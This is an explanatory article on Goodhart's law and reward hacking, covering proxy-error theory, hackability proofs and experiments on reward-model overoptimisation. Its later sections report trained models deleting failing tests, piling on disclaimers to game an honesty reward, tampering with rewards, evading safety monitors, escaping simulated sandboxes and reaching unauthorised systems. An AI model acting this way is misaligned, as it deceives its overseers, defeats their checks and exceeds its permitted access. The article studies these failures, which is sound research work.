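A better search finds candidates with higher proxy scores, but they don't necessarily serve the true goal better. Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone optimises it. Several mechanisms can cause this. Some only make the proxy less useful, while others make further optimisation harmful.

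### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the score. The student with the best exam result probably knows the subject well, but probably had some luck too.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. An instrument that measures wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting storm damage in the usual way.
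- Causal: acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. Wind measurements show where to build a windmill, but many windmills in one place can alter the wind there.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals responds to the proxy. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The regressional and extremal variants can appear when a search only picks among existing candidates. The causal variant requires an action that changes the world, and the adversarial one requires another agent. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some error. The harm it does depends on how that error is distributed.

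### Why normal errors do little harm

Suppose each candidate has a goal value $G$ and a proxy score $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ and the error $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, because the goal value and the error have the same distribution, so each accounts for half of the score on average.

The proxy overstates how good the candidate is, but optimising it still helps. About one candidate in 430 scores 4 or more, and their average goal value is 2.2, compared with 0 for a random choice. Selecting the same share of candidates by the goal itself would give an average of 3.1. Each additional point of proxy score adds half a point of expected goal value, however high the score is.

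Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this calculation to goals and errors that depend on each other. If the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then for large $m$

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

With equal variances, this is $m/2$ whatever the covariance. The paper assumes that the goal has the larger variance, which guarantees a positive fraction. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. For example, $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$ give $-m/4$. The proxy is then negatively correlated with the goal among all candidates, so a designer could discover the problem before optimising. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, a proxy that correlates positively with the goal before optimisation never becomes harmful.

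### What heavy-tailed errors change

The normal case is mild because extreme errors are very rare. A score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to consist of a goal value of 2 and an error of 2 as of a goal value of 0 and an error of 4. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post, explains why this even split disappears when the distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A very high score then usually consists of one huge part and one ordinary part, and if the error has the heavier tail, the huge part is almost always the error.

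Occasional large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose a bug in the evaluator affects one candidate in 1,000. The error has a standard deviation of 10 for the affected candidates and 1, as before, for the others. The table shows the expected goal value at each proxy score.

| Proxy score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bug | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
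| With the bug | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 1.56 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The bug hardly matters up to a proxy score of about 5. At a score of 7, a candidate is 23 times as likely to have the bug as not to have it, and its expected goal value is barely above that of a random candidate. At higher scores, the expected goal value would eventually climb again, by 1 for every 101 points of proxy score, because the bug's errors are normally distributed. It would not climb again if the errors were heavy-tailed.

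Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy score that is the sum of the true goal and an independent error. They prove that if the error's tail is heavy enough and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal value among candidates that score above $t$ approaches the average for all candidates as $t$ grows. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as with normal errors, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value among those scoring above $t$ grows without limit.

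El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens between these extremes for a goal that is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, the expected goal value rises to 0.90 as the score reaches 1, then stays there because any further increase in the score makes every possible goal value less likely by the same factor. If the error follows a power law, so that the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as a power of $x$, the expected goal value rises and then drops.

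Researchers call these outcomes benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law:

| Form | Effect of stricter selection on the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | It keeps improving, although the proxy says less and less about which of the selected candidates is best | Normal goal, normal error |
| Weak | It stops improving | Bounded goal, exponential error |
| Strong | It gets worse | Bounded goal, power-law error |

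The terms vary between papers. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum. When the goal falls back only to its average, they call the case "weak", El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it "strong", and Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic". Maier and colleagues, who use these results to argue for a general limit on optimisation, use "benign" for cases in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

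Even a high initial correlation between proxy and goal may not prevent optimisation from doing harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the power-law case for how selective a designer can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

### When the error depends on the goal

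If the error is independent of the goal, selecting by the proxy is never worse on average than choosing at random. For any given error, a candidate passes the threshold only if its goal value is high enough, and this condition can't lower the average goal value. So the harm in the bug example is a loss of earlier gains.

Dependence between the error and the goal removes this protection. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. If the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^2$, candidates that score above 100 have an average goal value of about 0.0001. If that chance is $1/x^3$, the average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail gives a lower average because an error of 100 then occurs only when the goal value is even closer to zero.

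El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an even worse case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every goal value but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal towards minus infinity. A designer who checked only the mean and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

It is unclear which case applies to the reward models used to train language models. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that one open reward model gave to 16,000 texts from a language model and found that they looked approximately normal. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, although a second test of the same reward model, on random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. The paper's reassuring theorems also require the errors to be independent of the goal, and they probably are not. The theorems treat optimisation either as selection above a threshold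 or as finding the exact best policy under a KL penalty, and real training may do neither.

A KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, and a policy raises the probability of errors above one million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. The policy behaves as before 99.999% of the time, so performance on the true goal hardly changes. With normally distributed errors, the same gain in reward would require a larger KL divergence as the errors grew. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

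### Leaving out something that matters

So far the error has been a random quantity. A proxy can also be exact about everything it measures and omit something else that the designer values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this situation with a list of attributes of the world, such as the revenue of a website and the well-being of its users. The model makes these assumptions:

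- The designer's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources limit which combinations of attributes are possible, and more of any attribute always uses more resources.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy increases with every attribute that it includes, but it omits at least one.
- The system optimises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could raise its score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

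Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. Suppose that the minimum of each attribute is zero and that the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If both start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, optimising the proxy could lead through these states:

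| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because the website has little revenue and plenty of diversity, so giving up a little diversity increases revenue a lot. Past the midpoint, the lost diversity outweighs the added revenue.

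Utility can rise even when an omitted attribute falls to its minimum. If all four attributes had started at 3, for a utility of 12, the final state would be an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add two conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level. The minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition usually holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns or takes ever more resources to increase. It fails if utility and resource use are both plain sums, because the system could then trade well-being for revenue one for one forever without changing the total.

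The model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* allows efficiency gains, which improve one thing without making anything else worse, as long as some resources are unused. But a system that optimises hard enough uses up all the resources, and every further gain on the proxy must then reduce an attribute that the proxy omits. A comment on the paper objects that the model rules out efficiency gains, but this is true only once the resources are used up.

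One remedy in the model is for the system to hold the omitted attributes constant, if it can. Raising a suitable proxy then raises utility. Another is for the designer to revise the proxy regularly so that it includes the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. In the table, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the designer should stop.

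According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang have similarly proved that an agent that optimises a limited set of measurements must under-invest in the aspects of quality those measurements leave out.

### When no imperfect proxy is completely safe

A cautious designer might ask for a proxy that can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards, this means that some policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

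$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that raises one return can never lower the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, the proxy is 0.9 and the true value is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true value falls to 1.

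The main theorem generalises this example to Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable. The set of policies must contain an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank its policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition, so a useful proxy on that set is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

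The proof uses the visit counts of a policy, which are the expected discounted numbers of times that it takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts multiplied by the rewards, so each reward defines one direction of steepest increase in the space of visit counts. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set contains policies that differ by such a step. If the directions are the same, the rewards rank all policies alike. (Adding the shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell is safe in this sense.)

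Restricting the policies to those with nearly the highest proxy return, or to those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because each of these sets also contains an open set. But Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The result guarantees only that some such proxy exists, so the one a designer writes may still be hackable.

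Later papers often leave out the conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports the finding as if an unhackable proxy always had to equal the true reward up to scaling. Wang and colleagues' survey describes hacking as optimisation that actually lowers the true reward, whereas the definition requires only a pair of policies for which it could. The theorem also doesn't cover language models. They have far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies they can represent don't contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets of this kind sometimes allow unhackable proxies and sometimes don't.

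The definition is also very strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever find those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

### Why the true reward often rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses visit counts to explain how the true reward can rise and then fall during optimisation. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A search that starts inside the solid can move straight in the direction of the proxy. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises too. When the search reaches a face, it has to slide along it, and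 the new direction may be more than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, in which case the true reward falls.

Suppose two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe a policy, with $x$ between −2 and 2, $y$ at least −1, and $x + 2y$ at most 4. The proxy is $y$ and the true reward is $x + y$, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. From (0, 0) the search moves straight up until it reaches the sloping boundary at (0, 2), then follows the boundary up and left to the corner at (−2, 3). The last column of the table shows the results if the true reward were instead $y - x$, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy.

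| Position | Proxy, $y$ | True reward, $x+y$ | Alternative, $y-x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−2, 3) | 3 | 1 | 5 |

In a larger environment the search meets many faces, and at each one the true reward may start to fall. The risk grows as optimisation continues, because the search moves in directions that are further and further from that of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues tested small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various angles to them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Designers don't choose proxies at random, so this share says little about how often it happens in practice. (The next section covers similar curves that researchers have measured in larger systems.)

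The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by at most an angle $\theta$. If the search moves at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$. The true reward can fall once this sum exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. When the proxy's direction has length 1, $\cos\varphi$ is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance in the space of visit counts. The search should therefore stop once this gain drops below $\sin\theta$.

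In the example, the gain per unit of distance is 1 on the way up and about 0.45 along the boundary. The second figure is below $\sin 45°$, about 0.71, so the search stops at (0, 2) and the true reward stays at 2. If the true reward were $y - x$, the rule would stop the search at the same place and miss 3 of the 5 points available at the corner. We can't tell from the proxy alone which case applies, and the rule guards against the worse one.

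In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in large environments, and a reliable upper limit on $\theta$. If the limit is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a costly but accurate measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement.

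## What experiments with faulty objectives have found

A proof that a proxy can mislead doesn't show that a real search will find the policies that exploit it. The first evidence that searches do find them was anecdotal. Controlled experiments followed in the 2020s, and AI developers have since begun to report on reward hacking in their own training environments.

### Early cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher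 than human players.

According to OpenAI, no boat could score as high by completing the course normally. The search had therefore worked, and the fault was in the score. Google DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The potential-based rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell can't change the best policy.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected similar stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and defined fitness as the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground instead, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. The new creatures had a heavy head on a long pole, and they fell head first,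 which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs, used the number of tests passed as its fitness function. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the tests then gave it and its competitors perfect scores.

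Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated those faster than their parents. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. After he randomised the inputs, the programs evolved to perform the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck.

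Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't use the stories to estimate how often such failures occur. The stories also don't show whether a weaker search would have avoided the same loopholes.

### Stronger agents and lower true rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents of different strengths on each, and scored the agents on a separate true reward. They measured strength mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

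| Environment | Faulty rewards | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a higher average speed across all cars. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic and slowed it slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake. For example, if 20 cars could all travel at 25 metres per second, but two stop and the other 18 speed up to 30, the average speed rises to 27, although the two stopped cars never arrive.

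In most of the environments, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward both before and after training, including in some where the true reward fell. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's warning that a good initial correlation offers little protection.

Longer training and more precise control could also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic environment, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward.

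An abrupt fall is hard to predict from weaker agents, so Pan and colleagues also tested three detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. The detectors gave a harmful policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 45% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

The researchers designed the rewards to be faulty, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. Some of the failures also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk. The true reward fell only because it measured the cost of treatment, so a patient with good insurance might consider the result a success.

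### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a search optimises a learned reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score.

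Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold reward, measured from the original policy's average, followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. In best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial rate at which the gold reward rises, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. The reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the logarithm makes the decline more gradual, and the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. That formula can't hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

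For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the formula also gives the gold reward for each $n$. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

| Responses drawn, n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Gold reward | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it successfully predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

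In these experiments, adding a KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would, but it did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the $\beta$ term mainly reflects the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since independent normal errors alone could not make the gold reward fall. The experiment can't measure the gap between the labels people give and what they want, which is an important source of error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

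### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements of the responses replace the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Adding a correction for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

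Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the result depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain of any policy is at most

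$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Ten times as much data therefore justifies a KL limit only about 2.3 higher.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, and one based on $M$ explained 57.1%. A formula based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to the first to distinguish between them. The results for the larger proxies supported $\sqrt{\log M}$ more clearly when the labels had no noise.

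The theory explains why the gain has a ceiling, but not why the true reward falls after the peak. In the paper's construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the true reward on average. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, and have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

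### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

In all these experiments, the harm was limited to the task the faulty reward was used for. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether a language model that learns to hack its reward also changes in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned the hacks and also began to deceive and sabotage.

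IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic had used these environments in developing its assistant, Claude. Scores on all the study's tests of misaligned behaviour rose sharply when the model learned to hack, although nobody had trained it to misbehave on them.

The wording of the training prompt changed how far the effect spread. Strict instructions not to hack made sabotage and lying more likely, according to the title of The Decoder's article. A plausible explanation is that training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward, even if the prompt forbids it. Rewarding a forbidden hack would therefore reinforce disobedience as well as the hack, whereas a model that is allowed to hack can earn the same reward while following its instructions.

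Wang and colleagues suggest a related mechanism, in which training on shortcuts teaches a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. The model could then apply this to any task with an evaluator, which would explain why harmless-looking hacks lead to attempts to get around oversight.

Because of the hints, the study shows what can follow from reward hacking but doesn't estimate how often a model would find the hacks on its own.

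### Training on eighty flawed environments

Anthropic's next experiment used loopholes that its developers had left by accident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, describes training a model of the company's large Opus class on 80 real training environments. In each environment, either a model had hacked the reward in an earlier training run or a quality review had found that one could.

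The researchers then placed the trained model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on recent security incidents. Another language model generated the result of each action, so the trained model could not affect real systems. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring. Exame (2026) reports that it also tried to obtain credentials.

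The researchers also ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the same model as it was before this training, and on several of Anthropic's public models. None of them misbehaved to the same degree. The two versions of the model differ only in the added training, so the comparison is good evidence that this training caused the change. But it can't show how much of the change came from the loopholes and how much came from further reinforcement learning on 80 environments. Training the starting model for equally long on the same environments with the loopholes fixed would separate the two effects.

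Every environment in the experiment also had a known flaw, which is far from normal. The experiment doesn't show how much misbehaviour would result if one environment in ten or one in a thousand were flawed. Exame similarly notes that the experiment was designed to study this behaviour and doesn't imply that agents in normal use look for ways to cheat.

Anthropic concludes that its efforts to find and repair flawed environments are a major reason its production models are unlikely to behave like this. The experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly, and Anthropic has an interest in it as the developer. The same post also includes less flattering evidence from Anthropic's own training runs.

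### Reward hacking that nobody set out to produce

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after it found signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to an earlier version of the model, changed the environments and resumed training.

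By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. Its automatic monitors had caught some flawed environments earlier, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

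Flaws in evaluations can have consequences outside the laboratory. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Also in July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

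Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its own incidents. The 80-environment experiment shows that such environments can lead to this kind of behaviour, but not that they did so in the models involved. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it has added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without going outside the permitted scope.

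### How often models hack

Published rates are hard to compare because they count different things. Anthropic's figure of over 10% is a share of environments, including some that were merely broken. It does not measure how many attempts in those environments involved a hack.

*Reward Hacking*, a third party's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks), gives a frequency for one behaviour, which involved information deliberately hidden from the model. According to the notes, monitors flagged the behaviour in about 0.2% of training episodes, and prompts asking the model to avoid it did not always prevent it. At that rate, a run of one million episodes would contain about 2,000 flagged cases, each of which could reinforce the behaviour if it earned a reward.

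The notes also list deleting failing tests instead of fixing the code, and entering placeholder data into what appeared to be live systems. They mention no clear case of deceptive action unrelated to the task and no sign of unexpected coherent goals. The behavior they describe is much milder than that of the model trained on 80 flawed environments.

Rates from deliberate tests can be far higher, and they depend heavily on what the model is asked to do. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI trained open models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. The table gives results for two of the models.

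| Model | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploit rate when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

The two models were equally able to find the exploits, but one was at least five times as likely to use them unprompted. Researchers who test a model by telling it to look for hacks would therefore miss the difference that matters most to a user. Even the unprompted figures come from models that had practised on exploits and were tested on tasks that researchers knew to be exploitable.

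None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary use. To produce one, researchers would need to take a random sample of real sessions and have people check the work itself, because a monitor's flags leave out any hacks it fails to detect.

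## How the search decides which errors in the objective matter

Suppose a proxy objective has two peaks. The accurate peak has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, and the faulty peak has a proxy score of 5 and a true value of −2. A local search ends at the accurate peak from 90% of starting points and at the faulty peak from the other 10%. One run from a random start therefore has an expected true value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.

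An engineer who wants a higher score can run the search from several random starts and keep the result with the best proxy score. That result is the faulty peak if even one start leads to it, so the expected true value of the result from $n$ starts is $3 \times 0.9^n - 2$.

| Starts | Chance of ending at the faulty peak | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
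| 4 | 34% | 2.4 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.6 | −0.95 |
| 20 | 88% | 4.5 | −1.6 |

A single run usually gets stuck at a local optimum, which protects the result from errors in the objective. Stronger optimisation also lowered the true reward in less artificial settings, such as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments and Pan and colleagues' experiments with traffic agents.

Weak search is not always safe, though. If the two basins swapped sizes, a single start would already have an expected true value of −1.7. If the honest peak had a proxy score of 6, extra starts would only help.

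### The best-scoring translation was empty

In machine translation, a poor search hid a faulty objective. A translation network gives every possible translation a probability, and a program then looks for the most probable one. There are far too many to check, so the program usually uses beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step.

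In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote an exact search that always finds the most probable translation but is too slow for practical use. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The table includes BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Returned nothing | BLEU |
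|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 partial translation | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Keep 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For over half the sentences, the network assigned its highest probability to an empty translation. Each extra token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so longer translations tend to be less probable. If a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is about 0.0008, so an empty translation is more probable if the network gives stopping immediately a probability of 0.001. Beam search usually avoids this error because ten possible first words are each more probable than stopping, so it drops the empty translation at the first step.

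Simple fixes did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search still often chose ones that were much too short. Dividing each translation's score by its length made the translations about the right length, but exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0 BLEU on a subset of the sentences). Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need just the right amount of search error, which they called highly unsatisfactory.

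### A test that separates the two failures

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2022) describes the Optimization Verification test. The engineer takes a solution known to be better than the one the search found and scores both on the objective. If the better solution scores higher, the objective ranks the two correctly and the search failed. If it scores the same or lower, the objective is wrong.

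One of Ng's examples is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. The engineer computes the reward for the pilot's landing. If it is higher than the reward for the helicopter's own landing, the learning algorithm needs work. Otherwise, the reward function needs work. The test works even if the pilot's landing isn't the best possible one. When a system makes many mistakes, the engineer can repeat the test on each. If 95% of them come from the objective, even a perfect search would fix only about 5%.

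The test requires a good solution for comparison, which may not exist for a task that nobody can yet do well. It can also mislead if the system couldn't produce that solution. If the pilot's landing needs movements that the helicopter's policy can't represent, the fault is an approximation error, but the test will indicate a search failure.

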